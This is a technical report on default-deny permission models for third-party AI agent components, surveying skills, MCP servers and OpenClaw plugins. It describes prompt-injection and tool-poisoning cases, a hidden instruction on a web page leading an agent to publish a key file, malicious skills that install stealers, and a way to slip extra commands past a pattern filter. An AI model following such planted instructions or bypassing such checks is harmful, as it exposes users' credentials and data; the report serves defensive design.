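# Default-Deny Permission Models for Third-Party Components of AI Agent Systems

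## What is a third-party component, and what does default-deny mean?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer by reading files, running commands, fetching web pages and sending messages. Many users extend their agent with third-party components, which are parts that other people wrote, much as they add extensions to a browser. They usually know nothing about the people who wrote them. Under a default-deny permission model, each component starts with no rights, and the system refuses whatever nobody has expressly allowed. A right is permission for a kind of action on a stated target, such as reading one folder or contacting one host.

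### Agents, tools and the parts people add

The model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a file-reading tool and a file path. The host, an ordinary program around the model, parses the request, runs the tool and adds the output to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to generate its next words. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Only the host, or something the host started, can affect files or network connections, so a check can run outside the model, where the model's mistakes do not affect it.

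In this report, a component is any third-party part of an agent. One of several kinds is the skill, which *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes as a folder with a file named SKILL.md. That file holds a name, a description and written instructions for some kind of task, and the folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. When the agent uses the skill, the instructions enter the model's context and can lead the agent to open the documents or run the scripts with the agent's own privileges.

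An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from late 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) traces a call through the protocol. The model's request goes to a client inside the host, and the client sends the server a structured message with the tool's name and inputs only after the host has applied its policy or asked the user. Some servers run on someone else's machine, and others run on the user's own machine as a process that the host starts. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) contrasts skills, which execute locally with the user's privileges, with MCP, whose code it places on separately administered servers. That contrast holds for remote servers but not for local ones, which also run on the user's computer.

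"Plugin" has the least precise meaning of these terms. It has meant a vendor-specific description of a web service, and in some coding agents it now means a package that installs several other components at once. A hook is a command that the host runs at a fixed moment, such as before every tool call or at the start of a session, without the model choosing to run it. A pipeline stage is one step of a workflow, with its own inputs, outputs and permissions. A skill or an MCP server can do the work of a stage.

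For permissions, the more useful division is between components that bring code and components that bring text. Many skills contain only text. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*. They found scripts in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from the other sources. A text-only skill has no process of its own to restrict, because the agent carries out any actions that result from it.

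A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose an agent writes the documentation for a software project with three components from three unknown authors. A fetcher downloads reference pages from one documentation site. A converter reads the project's files and runs one program, say Pandoc, which translates between document formats. A publisher sends the finished document to the team's public site. Their needs are modest:

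| Component | Hosts it must contact | Programs it must run | Data it must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | one documentation site | none | none |
| Converter | none | Pandoc | the project folder |
| Publisher | the team's public site | none | the finished document and one upload key |

### What a program inherits from the user

Without a permission model, each of the three would have far more access than its row in the table lists. Operating systems check access mostly by account. An agent's process runs under the account of the user who started it, and so, normally, does every process the agent starts. If the converter's script opens a private login key in the user's home folder, the read succeeds because the user's account has permission to read the file. The system doesn't check who wrote the script. A new process also usually receives a copy of its parent's environment variables,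 where developers often keep the keys to paid services, and on an ordinary desktop it can open a connection to almost any host.

Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning the power a component has only because the process or account it runs in has it. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that beyond accessing files, a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions, so its requests to a mail server or code host appear to come from the agent.

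*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that installing a skill adds no privileges to a session but lets the skill direct how the agent uses the privileges it already has. To measure the extent of this, the researchers scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and a second marketplace, SkillsMP, in July and August 2026. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 35% that they could read files, 31% that they could contact the network and 13% that they could reach credentials. A language model inferred these abilities from the contents of each package, so the figures describe what skills could do but give little evidence of how often they do it. The researchers also deliberately excluded the most popular and the unused listings, and they warn against treating the percentages as marketplace-wide rates.

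### Three principles from 1975

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Default-deny for agent components rests mainly on three of them: least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation.

Least privilege requires that every program operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle is mainly meant to limit damage from accident or error, so it applies even to components nobody suspects of malice. It also makes failures easier to investigate. If the team's upload key leaks and only the publisher component could read it, the team has one component to examine instead of three.

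Default-deny is based on the principle of fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The alternative is a blocklist, which lists what to refuse and allows everything else.

Suppose the operator wants to keep the converter away from secrets. A blocklist might cover two folders, one with the user's login keys and one with cloud credentials. A default-deny rule would allow the converter to read only the project folder. Later, the user installs OpenClaw, which keeps its keys in a settings file elsewhere in the home folder. The blocklist does not cover that file, so the converter can read it, though nobody decided to allow this. The default-deny rule blocks access to the file without any change. The security company Koi (2026) reported that a ClawHub skill disguised as a weather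 tool read this OpenClaw settings file and sent its contents to an outside address.

Default-deny also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the operator mistypes the project folder in the default-deny rule, the converter fails on its first run and somebody fixes the rule, whereas a mistyped blocklist entry leaves the secret exposed while everything appears to work. Saltzer and Schroeder argue more generally that a faulty permission mechanism tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a faulty exclusion mechanism tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use. However, default-deny requires somebody to write down what each component needs, and legitimate work stops whenever the list leaves something out.

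Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A check inside the agent's file-reading tool does not satisfy this requirement, because the converter's script can open files directly. Sandboxes put a barrier around the whole process largely for this reason. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in between. A user's one-time approval at installation is a remembered result of this kind.

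The converter needs what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A converter that can read the whole project but contact no host is close to confined, provided that it cannot pass the data to something with a connection. In this pipeline it does pass data on, because its output goes to the publisher. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules, and that seems the right way to treat them here.

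### Malicious components and honest ones that go astray

A component can be harmful by design. Yang and colleagues distinguish two channels for such attacks, code and instructions. In an example of the more familiar code channel, Liu and colleagues show a skill described as a harmless calculator whose script opens a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The instruction channel needs no code, because the agent does the harm by following the skill's text. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step directs the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

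Harm can also come through a component whose author did not intend any. Prompt injection happens when an agent reads material containing text that it wrongly follows as an instruction. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data once both are in the context.

In the documentation example, suppose somebody edits a page on the reference site and hides a sentence in it for AI agents, which states that a complete manual must include the contents of the user's key file. The fetcher downloads the page. The agent treats the sentence as part of its task and passes the key file to the converter, which formats it, and the publisher puts the result on a public site. All three components work as designed, so a reviewer who read all their code before installation would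 have found nothing wrong.

The two dangers share some techniques. Shen and colleagues describe tool poisoning, in which a malicious author hides instructions in a tool's description so that the agent follows them while choosing among tools, even if it never runs the poisoned one. The dangers differ in whether the attack comes from the package itself or from material that passes through it, and inspecting the package can help only in the first case.

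Default-deny limits both attacks because it does not depend on intent. If the converter may read only the project folder, it cannot read the key file, whether the instruction came from a dishonest author or a doctored web page. But if the hidden sentence had contained an instruction to send out a confidential passage from the project folder, every step would have used a permission that the job requires, and the passage would have gone out. Default-deny narrows what an attack can reach, but the remaining risk may still be serious for a pipeline that reads private files and publishes to the world.

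Benign components probably account for most of the exposure. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, seven in ten listings could do at least one consequential thing, such as running shell commands, while about one in twenty were judged malicious or suspicious.

### How many skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from a fraction of a percent to nearly half, mostly because the studies count different things. The most careful broad count comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. Pattern matching flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and 762 triggered at least one alert. Manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. A single actor had produced 54.1% of the 157. The count excludes any malicious skill that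 the pattern matching missed.

Later in the year Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 by hand and found clear intent to compromise the user in only 95. They reclassified the rest as harmless, risky but well meant, or impossible to judge. By their stricter standard, the rate is about one in a thousand.

Marketplace scanners give far higher numbers. When Holzbauer and colleagues gathered their data in March 2026, ClawHub's reports marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 6.0% on another marketplace, SkillsDirectory. The researchers compared flagged skills with the surrounding projects in their GitHub repositories, and only 15 of 2,887 skill-repository pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. Because the check requires a repository, we can infer little from it about packages that exist only on ClawHub.

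Scanners also make errors, which matter a great deal when malicious skills are rare. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best detector that any marketplace runs missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of benign ones. At those rates, a scan of 100,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, would catch about 95 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag nearly 17,800 others. The test set contained many artificial skills, so real error rates may differ, but a user who faces that many warnings will learn to ignore them.

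Averages also hide sudden waves, the best known of which is ClawHavoc. At the start of February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from what looked like one campaign. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video summarisers and misspelled versions of ClawHub's own tool. Their professional-looking documentation listed prerequisites that sent Windows users to a password-protected archive and told Mac users to paste a script into the terminal. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent by the month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

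Koi sells protection against such attacks, but academic work broadly supports its account. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for skill scanners, combines artificial samples with 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, 607 of which use the fake-prerequisite trick. After removing duplicates from the 703, Yang and colleagues had 193 distinct skills and confirmed 148 as malicious.

ClawHavoc also shows a limit of default-deny. If the agent tries to install the fake prerequisite, a supervisor (the trusted part of the agent system that starts components and has their rights enforced) can refuse, because nobody granted the skill a right to run that program. If the user pastes the script into a terminal, it runs under the user's own account and outside the agent, where rules for components do not apply.

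## What rights do agent frameworks give components today?

Few agents in use today start a new component with no rights. An OpenClaw plugin, a locally run MCP server or a skill in Claude Code can initially do roughly whatever the user's account can, and its manifest, if it has one, describes the component but doesn't limit it. OpenClaw and Claude Code both offer a sandbox, but the user has to switch it on.

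### OpenClaw plugins run inside the gateway

OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind the ClawHub marketplace, runs on the user's machine and is built around a long-running program called the gateway. The gateway connects to chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, routes incoming messages into the agent's sessions and controls access to the system (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*). As of 9 September 2026, the gateway also holds the configuration and the credentials, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*.

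OpenClaw runs native plugins, which are packages of code that extend its gateway, in the gateway's own process. This was still the case on 26 October 2026, when OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advised operators to "treat them as trusted code". GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an entry in a database of security advisories, had taken the same position in March, when it classed a function that plugins use to run system commands as part of the trusted plugin boundary. On that view, a plugin that runs commands on the machine is using a permission it already has, so this is not a vulnerability.

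Code in one process shares the same memory and account, and the operating system cannot treat one part of it differently from another. A native plugin runs in the gateway's process, so it can contact any host, start any program and read any file that the gateway can, and in principle it can search the gateway's memory for credentials. OpenClaw's rules about which tools the agent may use do not stop this, because the plugin's code can call the operating system directly. If the documentation team installed its three components as native plugins, the fetcher, which needs access to only one website, could read the publisher's upload key.

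Every native OpenClaw plugin must ship a manifest. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin manifest*, as of 23 November 2026, the only mandatory fields are an identifier and a schema that formally describes the settings the plugin accepts. OpenClaw reads the manifest before it runs any of the plugin's code, so it can reject a bad configuration without executing the plugin. It treats a missing or invalid manifest as an error. These checks catch mistakes in the settings but don't restrict what the code does once it runs.

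The manifest also has several dozen optional fields, but none is for declaring the hosts a plugin may contact, the programs it may run or the files it may read. One field lists network endpoints, but OpenClaw uses it to classify connections to model providers. Another, displayed under the heading "Capabilities", lists what the plugin adds to the user interface. As of May 2026, OpenClaw sorted plugins into types by what they registered when they loaded, and by then a plugin's code is already running.

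### What OpenClaw checks at installation

The operator has more control over whether a plugin gets installed and loaded. As of 26 October, an operator could list the plugins that OpenClaw may load, and OpenClaw recommended doing so and pinning exact versions. OpenClaw warns users before they install a plugin from a new source, such as an arbitrary code repository. It gives no such warning for its own catalogue or ClawHub, which it treats as trusted, but it asks for extra confirmation when ClawHub has marked a release as suspicious. Koi found the ClawHavoc skills on ClawHub in February, so the absence of a warning is little evidence that a plugin is safe.

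OpenClaw no longer relies on a built-in scanner to block dangerous code during installation. Instead, the operator can supply a checking program that OpenClaw runs after fetching a plugin or skill and before installing it. The program returns "allow", "warn" or "block". A warning halts the installation until the operator confirms, and a block is final. If the program itself fails, OpenClaw refuses the installation. Operators who don't supply a program get no such check. The check also controls only whether a component is installed, so an installed native plugin still has the same access as the gateway.

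The third-party plugin *Agent Permissions*, made by the agent-hosting company Clawnify, fills part of this gap. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and sorts it into allow, ask or deny. Clawnify says the plugin uses a general-purpose hook because OpenClaw reserves its interface for trusted tool policies to bundled plugins. It also says OpenClaw lets a tool call go ahead when a hook crashes, so the plugin catches its own errors and refuses the call.

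By default, though, the plugin allows every call that no rule matches, so it works like a blocklist. A strict mode, which the operator must turn on, prompts for approval of anything not expressly allowed. Even then, the plugin covers only tool calls, so it doesn't check when another native plugin opens a file from its own code. Since both plugins run in the same process, a malicious one could in principle also tamper with the one that checks its calls.

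### Skills in OpenClaw and the optional sandbox

A skill acts on the machine through the agent, which carries out the skill's instructions using tools. The most powerful of these tools runs shell commands. As of 9 September 2026, OpenClaw by default left sandboxing off and let this tool run commands on the gateway's machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw explains these defaults by describing the product, as shipped, as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. That reasonably describes who gives the agent orders, but it does not cover the people who wrote the skills, whom the operator usually does not know.

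File tools are also fairly open. By default, OpenClaw confines its patching tool, which edits files, to the agent's workspace folder, but a similar limit on reading is optional. The patching limit gives little protection while the agent can run any shell command.

When enabled, the sandbox is close to default-deny. Its standard form is a container with no network connection, a read-only system disk and an unprivileged user account. Tools inside it cannot see the agent's workspace unless the operator mounts it, either as read-only or writable. OpenClaw also refuses to mount a fixed list of system folders and folders that commonly hold credentials, and the operator cannot disable that list. If a command specifies the sandbox and no sandbox is running, the command fails instead of running on the host.

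Suppose the documentation team installs its components as skills and turns the sandbox on. The converter works once the operator mounts the project folder and puts Pandoc in the container. If the fetcher and the publisher connect through their own scripts, they fail until the operator opens a connection, because the container has no network access. OpenClaw applies sandbox settings and tool lists to a whole agent rather than to each skill, so if all three skills serve one agent, the converter can also use a connection opened for the fetcher.

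The team could give each skill its own agent, but it would then have to limit access between agents. As of 26 October, OpenClaw let agents on the same gateway message each other by default, and an agent outside the sandbox could read the sessions of an agent inside it. OpenClaw has settings that restrict both. By default, an agent with access to the messaging tool could also send messages from one chat service to another, so a skill could get the agent to pass on data without the skill opening a connection itself.

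When the sandbox is on, it encloses the agent's tools but not native plugins, which run in the gateway on the host. The operator can enclose the plugins too by running the whole gateway in a container. This protects the rest of the machine, but a bad plugin would still share the container with every credential the gateway holds.

The operator mostly controls these settings, but the agent can request lasting changes through a tool separate from the one it uses to inspect the gateway, which cannot write to the configuration. In a restricted session, a person must approve the request. In the default full-access mode, OpenClaw makes the changes it permits without asking for approval, although its other restrictions on tools, files and sandboxing still apply. An instruction hidden in a skill or web page could therefore lead the agent to request a change that nobody sees. The operator can run one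 command to print the sandbox settings in force and another to audit the installation for risky settings.

### Agent Skills in Claude Code and other products

OpenClaw is one of many products that load skills. Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that several dozen products had adopted it by August 2026, including the coding agents OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

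The Agent Skills standard requires a skill to have only a name and a description. An optional field, `allowed-tools`, lists the tools the skill may use, but products do not have to act on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks the field when it authorises a tool. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it, so a skill there gets whatever tools the surrounding application provides. A product that does use the list limits the skill only if it refuses unlisted tools, and it might instead just skip the permission prompt for listed ones.

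A skill's access also depends on where it runs. Through the Claude API, it runs in a sandbox. In Claude Code, it runs with the full privileges of the user's machine unless the user turns on the file and network isolation modes, which Anthropic added after the format came out. Li and colleagues conclude that a claim about a skill's isolation applies only to one particular deployment. Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI have adopted the same format, but what a skill can reach in each of them depends on that product's own settings. Limits set in one product do not apply to the skill in another.

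Plugins made for coding agents also don't limit rights when OpenClaw loads them. OpenClaw accepts four outside plugin formats, including those of Claude Code and Codex. It takes skills and hooks from these packages, plus commands and default settings from Claude's. A package in Claude's layout doesn't need a manifest. These plugins are essentially containers, and their parts get whatever rights the host gives to skills and hooks.

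Li and colleagues describe the resulting problem as a consent gap. The user approves a skill based on the actions declared in its description and optional fields, but the skill gets permission to do anything the agent can do on the machine. The converter would declare that it reads the project folder and runs Pandoc, but it could also read login keys and contact any host. The approval lasts across sessions and still applies if the author later changes the skill.

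In December 2025, security researchers showed that a skill running live ransomware could read and write files, download code and open connections without another prompt once the user had approved it. A campaign in July 2026 used similar access and passed 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. It collected login keys, cloud credentials and other tokens from developers' machines and from the servers that build their software.

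In practice, the size of the gap depends on how often the host prompts the user for permission. Clawnify says it modelled its strict mode, which prompts for anything not expressly allowed, on Claude Code, and a user who reads such prompts would catch some misuse. But a prompt covers only the decision to run a script, which then does everything its author wrote. The model cannot help much because, as Li and colleagues note, a skill's script normally runs without its source code entering the model's context, so the agent sees only the output.

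A skill can also affect sessions in which nobody uses it. Coding agents read standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md when they start. Any skill that can write to those files can add instructions, which the agent will follow in later sessions with no sign of where they came from. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic still advises users to install skills only from trusted sources.

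### MCP servers and the question of who is calling

Unless the host confines it, a local MCP server has the same ambient authority as a script. A remote server cannot access anything on the user's machine, but it receives whatever the agent sends it and may hold credentials for other services.

Every server publishes a list of its tools and the inputs each one takes. This list restricts the form of the agent's requests but not what the server's code does, so a tool that converts documents could also upload them. No one has to review a server before people install it.

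A remote server may also let outsiders use the rights it has been given. Suppose the publisher is a remote MCP server. The team gives it the upload key once, and the server stays authorized. If it doesn't check who sends each later request, anyone who can reach its address can publish pages on the team's site without ever seeing the key. The site can't distinguish these requests from the team's, because they all arrive from the same server with the same valid key. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion.

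In March 2026 they published a measurement of how common it is. Their tool finds where a server's code starts to execute an incoming tool request, follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorisation check along the way. If it finds authorisation logic but cannot tell whether the logic applies to every call, it starts the server and calls the server's tool to see whether the call succeeds. On a random sample of 100 projects, the measurement tool recognised about nine in ten authorisation checks, with false positives below 5%.

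Of 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, 2,846 (46.4%) had insecure authorisation. Of these, 1,279 had no check at all, 242 checked once and stored the result, and 1,639 checked while running but relied on remembered state or partial checks. These figures add up to more than 2,846 because some servers fall into several groups. Another 2,554 servers were classified as secure, and the remaining 737 as neither. Among the classified servers, about 53% were insecure.

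Popularity did not guarantee security, since only 23 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, were secure. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server's machine. Others had already reported two of the eight, and developers have since fixed another.

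Some of the flawed servers are powerful. One passes its inputs directly to the version-control program Git, which an attacker can configure to launch other programs. Others let any caller control a browser, mouse and keyboard. Some log in once to Slack or Amazon's cloud service and then act for any caller.

The 46.4% figure is the share of servers that would accept a stranger's request, and the share that strangers can actually reach is presumably smaller. Many local servers communicate only with the host that started them, through a private channel that a stranger on the internet cannot access. The live tests did not reflect this limit, because the researchers put a proxy in front of every server so that they could call local and remote ones in the same way.

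Huang and colleagues do not blame the protocol itself, which leaves each developer to decide how long an authorisation lasts and whom it covers. They contrast this with Android, where the operating system checks permissions at fixed points regardless of how an app is written. A user who wants default-deny can therefore have a supervisor restrict which tools their own agent calls, but the supervisor cannot control what a remote server does for other callers.

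### The defaults side by side

The entries for OpenClaw follow its own documentation, and those for MCP and Agent Skills mainly follow Li and colleagues.

| Component | What it can reach when new | Does a manifest limit it? | Isolation | Who can change this | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw native plugin | Any host, program or file open to the gateway | No | None, unless the whole gateway runs in a container | Operator | October–November 2026 |
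| OpenClaw skill | The same, through the agent's tools and without prompts | The skill standard requires no limit | Sandbox, off by default | Operator; in full-access sessions the agent can also request some changes | September–October 2026 |
| Local MCP server | Whatever the user's account can reach | No; the tool list describes requests only | Varies by host | User, through the host | August 2026 |
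| Remote MCP server | Data the agent sends, plus the server's own accounts | No; the tool list describes requests only | Runs on another machine | The server's operator | August 2026 |
| Skill in Claude Code | Whatever the user's account can reach | Claude Code consults `allowed-tools` | File and network isolation, off by default | User | August 2026 |
| Skill through the Claude API | What the sandbox allows | The standard requires no limit | Sandbox, on | Anthropic | August 2026 |
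| Skill in Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI | Depends on the product | The standard requires no limit | Depends on the product | The product's maker and the user | August 2026 |

### An earlier design with a binding manifest

Earlier components had less freedom, as with the plugins OpenAI supported in ChatGPT from 2023 until 9 April 2024. Each plugin was a web service on its developer's servers, so none of its code ran on the user's machine. Its manifest pointed to a formal list of operations, and ChatGPT could request only those. Users enabled plugins for a single conversation, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before it appeared in the store.

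Li and colleagues compare ChatGPT plugins, MCP and Agent Skills on nine points. Four of these follow from the specification and so apply in every product: what form a component's instructions take, whether instructions are separated from data, whether a component declares what it needs, and how broadly and for how long a user trusts it. They judge that the plugin design prevented the exposure on all four and that Agent Skills leaves it open. MCP falls in between, since it keeps some separation between instructions and data and its tool lists declare something, but its trust model has no enforcement.

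Their main argument is that neither users nor auditors can tell whether a skill's sandbox is tight enough, because the skill never had to declare what it needs. If the converter's author had declared that it needs Pandoc and one folder, anyone could see that a sandbox with network access is too loose. Research systems such as AgentBound and SkillGuard try to add such declarations for MCP servers and skills.

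The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and for plugins they assess the design. The manifest limited what ChatGPT could request, but not what a developer's server did with the data it received. A study of the plugins themselves was less favourable. For a master's thesis, *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system*, Ren (2024) collected 1,033 plugins and found that the manifests of 373 were openly readable on the web.

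Ren then sent requests disguised as legitimate ones to the plugins' services from outside ChatGPT. Of 345 services, 173 returned valid data. Of these, 141 asked for no credential, which may be harmless where a service offers only public information. The other 32 were supposed to require a credential. After Ren reported the problems to OpenAI, a second test found 89 services open without a credential, down from 141. Ren attributes the drop to better security, but OpenAI had shut the plugin system down by then, so it could also have come from developers switching off their servers.

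About 70 of the plugins studied in the thesis used OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. The request can include a scope, which names the access wanted, such as reading an email address. In 47.9% of these plugins the scope was missing or blank, which leaves the service that holds the account to decide what to grant. Another 12.7% asked for very broad access, with scopes such as "all", and 9.9% asked to read and write data. The sample is small, so one plugin shifts each figure by about 1.4 points.

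Even a careful user could learn little from some manifests. One developer, MixerBox, used a single manifest for 17 plugins, including a calculator, a calendar assistant and a PDF reader. All of them presented the same permission settings, so users could not tell from the file what the calculator needed.

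## How are a component's rights described?

A manifest can limit a component only if it states rights in a form that software can check. Manifests in Skillware, an open framework for packaging agent skills, mix rules that software can check with rules that it can't. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) includes the manifest of a skill that screens cryptocurrency wallets. The manifest requires the wallet address to match a fixed pattern, which a program can test before every call. It also lists rules in English, one of which forbids contact with unauthorised endpoints. The manifest doesn't list the authorised endpoints, so software can't use it to tell whether a connection is allowed.

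### The parts of a right

A right that software can check has an action, a target and usually some limits and a duration. The action is a verb such as read, run or contact, and the target is a folder, a program or a host. Limits narrow the action further, for example to read-only access. The duration sets when the right ends, which may be after one call, at the end of a session or never. For the documentation pipeline, a full set of rights might look like this:

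| Component | Action | Target | Limits | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | Contact | The documentation site | Downloads only | One run |
| Converter | Read | The project folder | No changes to files | One run |
| Converter | Run | Pandoc | No network connection | One run |
| Publisher | Read | The finished document and the upload key | No other secrets | One upload |
| Publisher | Contact | The team's public site | Only the finished document | One upload |

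If an author leaves out part of a right's description, the right has no limit of that kind. A right to "contact" with no target covers any host, and a right with no duration lasts until somebody withdraws it.

Limits and durations are hard to fix in advance because a component's needs change with the task. *SkillScope* (2026) calls this task-conditioned over-privilege, where the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. If a user wants a draft only for private reading, the publishing component has no reason to upload anything, even though its manifest correctly lists uploading. A manifest written once can state the most that a component ever needs, but a person or another mechanism has to narrow those rights for each run.

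### AgentManifest, a vocabulary for MCP servers

Software can compare a request with a policy only if both use the same names for actions. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agent Execution*, proposed such a vocabulary as part of AgentBound, a permission framework for MCP servers. Their manifest format, AgentManifest, has 18 entries in five categories:

- **Files:** read, write, delete.
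- **System:** read environment variables, set them, run commands, control other processes.
- **Network:** make outgoing connections, accept incoming ones, use Bluetooth.
- **Peripherals:** camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture.
- **Others:** location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to it.

The published version of *AgentBound* (2026) describes how the researchers derived the list. They searched the academic literature for applications of AI agents, kept 11 of 23 results and extracted 16 uses, such as web retrieval, tutoring and robotics. They broke each use into technical actions and matched every action to the closest Android permission. They then compared these permissions with the macOS system that controls which apps may access private data and devices. This led them to drop entries that make sense only on a phone, such as body sensors, and to merge near-duplicates,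 such as precise and approximate location. They also added environment variables, process control and the clipboard, which desktop programs need.

The literature search dates from January 2026, but the 2025 version already contained the same 18 entries, so the search seems to have mostly confirmed an existing list.

Bühler and colleagues call their entries capabilities. MCP servers also declare "capabilities", but *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that those declarations only determine which protocol features the client and server will use. They neither grant a process authority nor remove it.

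### SkillGuard and rights over context

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a permission vocabulary for skills. It attaches verbs to each of 21 protected objects, such as files, web pages and secrets, so a skill can request READ_FILE without DELETE_FILE. It sorts the objects into eight groups and gives every specific permission a protection level, such as normal or dangerous. The system is designed to send requests for dangerous permissions to the user.

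The largest difference from AgentManifest is the group of rights that covers the agent itself. Pan and colleagues argue that a skill can both cause actions, such as a file read or a web request, and put text into the agent's context, which changes the agent's behavior before it calls any tool. They therefore include rights to load outside content into the context, call registered tools, hand work to other agents and change the permission policy, for example by installing a hook.

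| Area | AgentManifest | SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete | The same, plus separate objects for source code and version-control commits |
| Network | Outgoing, incoming, Bluetooth | Fetching a page, posting data, operating a browser, calling an outside service |
| Programs | Run commands, control processes | Containers, processes, interactive sessions |
| Secrets | No separate entry; environment variables often hold them | A group of their own |
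| System settings | Environment variables | Environment variables, shell profiles, scheduled jobs, installed packages |
| The agent itself | None | Tools, other agents, context, policy |

In the documentation pipeline, the fetcher's AgentManifest would list only outgoing network access. Its SkillGuard manifest could also state that the fetcher brings outside text into the agent's context, which is how the hidden instruction on the reference page got in. But a context right controls only whether text enters, so if the operator allows the fetcher to load pages from the reference site, a page that has been tampered with will enter too.

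### The converter's request in both styles

Suppose the converter returns its text to the agent instead of saving it, so it needs no right to write files. Its AgentManifest would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Converts project files with Pandoc.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.system.exec"
  ]
}
```

A SkillGuard manifest for the same component, following the published grammar, could be:

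```json
{
  "skill_metadata": { "name": "converter" },
  "permissions": [
    {
      "capability": "file.read",
      "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "resource_scope": ["project/"] }
    },
    {
      "capability": "shell.execute",
      "effect": "confirm",
      "constraints": { "denied_command_patterns": ["^(?!pandoc )"] }
    }
  ]
}
```

The AgentManifest version mentions neither the project folder nor Pandoc. In Bühler and colleagues' design, the user supplies and approves specific folders, environment variables and web addresses when the server starts. The manifest's author can fill in a value that never changes, such as the one address a weather server uses, but folders that differ from run to run need fresh consent each time. Bühler and colleagues describe no similar step for programs, so the converter's right to run commands would cover any program it can find.

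The SkillGuard version narrows both rights. The "effect" field can be allow, confirm or deny, and "confirm" means the user decides when the action comes up. An entry can also record who granted the right and when it expires. A software project usually contains source code, which SkillGuard treats as a separate object, so the author might have to add an entry for the source code as well.

SkillGuard limits commands with a blocklist of forbidden patterns, which is weaker than it looks. The pattern in the example blocks every command that doesn't begin with "pandoc", so it acts as a rough allowlist. But a shell accepts several commands on one line, so a line that begins with "pandoc" and then runs a program that uploads files would get past the pattern. Pan and colleagues themselves conclude that some high-risk permissions need allowlists.

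### How narrow should a right be?

A right covers everything inside its target, including things its author did not foresee. Bühler and colleagues describe a server, from a public collection of malicious MCP servers, that offers to look up places on Google Maps. Its description is harmless, but its code converts two lists of numbers to text and joins them to form the address of an unrelated machine, which it contacts instead of Google. The address appears nowhere in readable form. A general right to outgoing connections covers both addresses, whereas a right to contact only Google's mapping address excludes the attacker's machine even if nobody has found the hidden address.

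The same reasoning applies to reading. The converter, for example, should be able to read only the project folder. When Bühler and colleagues proposed a manifest that gave one MCP server the general right to read environment variables, a maintainer of the server objected. The server used a few specific variables, and the maintainer wanted the right to cover only those. Similarly, the publisher needs one upload key and shouldn't see the others.

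A network right can be too broad even when it names the host. Pan and colleagues describe an email skill into which an attacker had inserted an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. Forwarding uses the same network permissions as ordinary sending, which the manifest already listed. They propose limiting network rights to particular domains or addresses, which would stop a skill from contacting a stranger's server. But the forwarded messages presumably travel through the user's normal email service, which any working limit would have to allow. Blocking the forwarding without blocking ordinary sending would require a limit on recipients.

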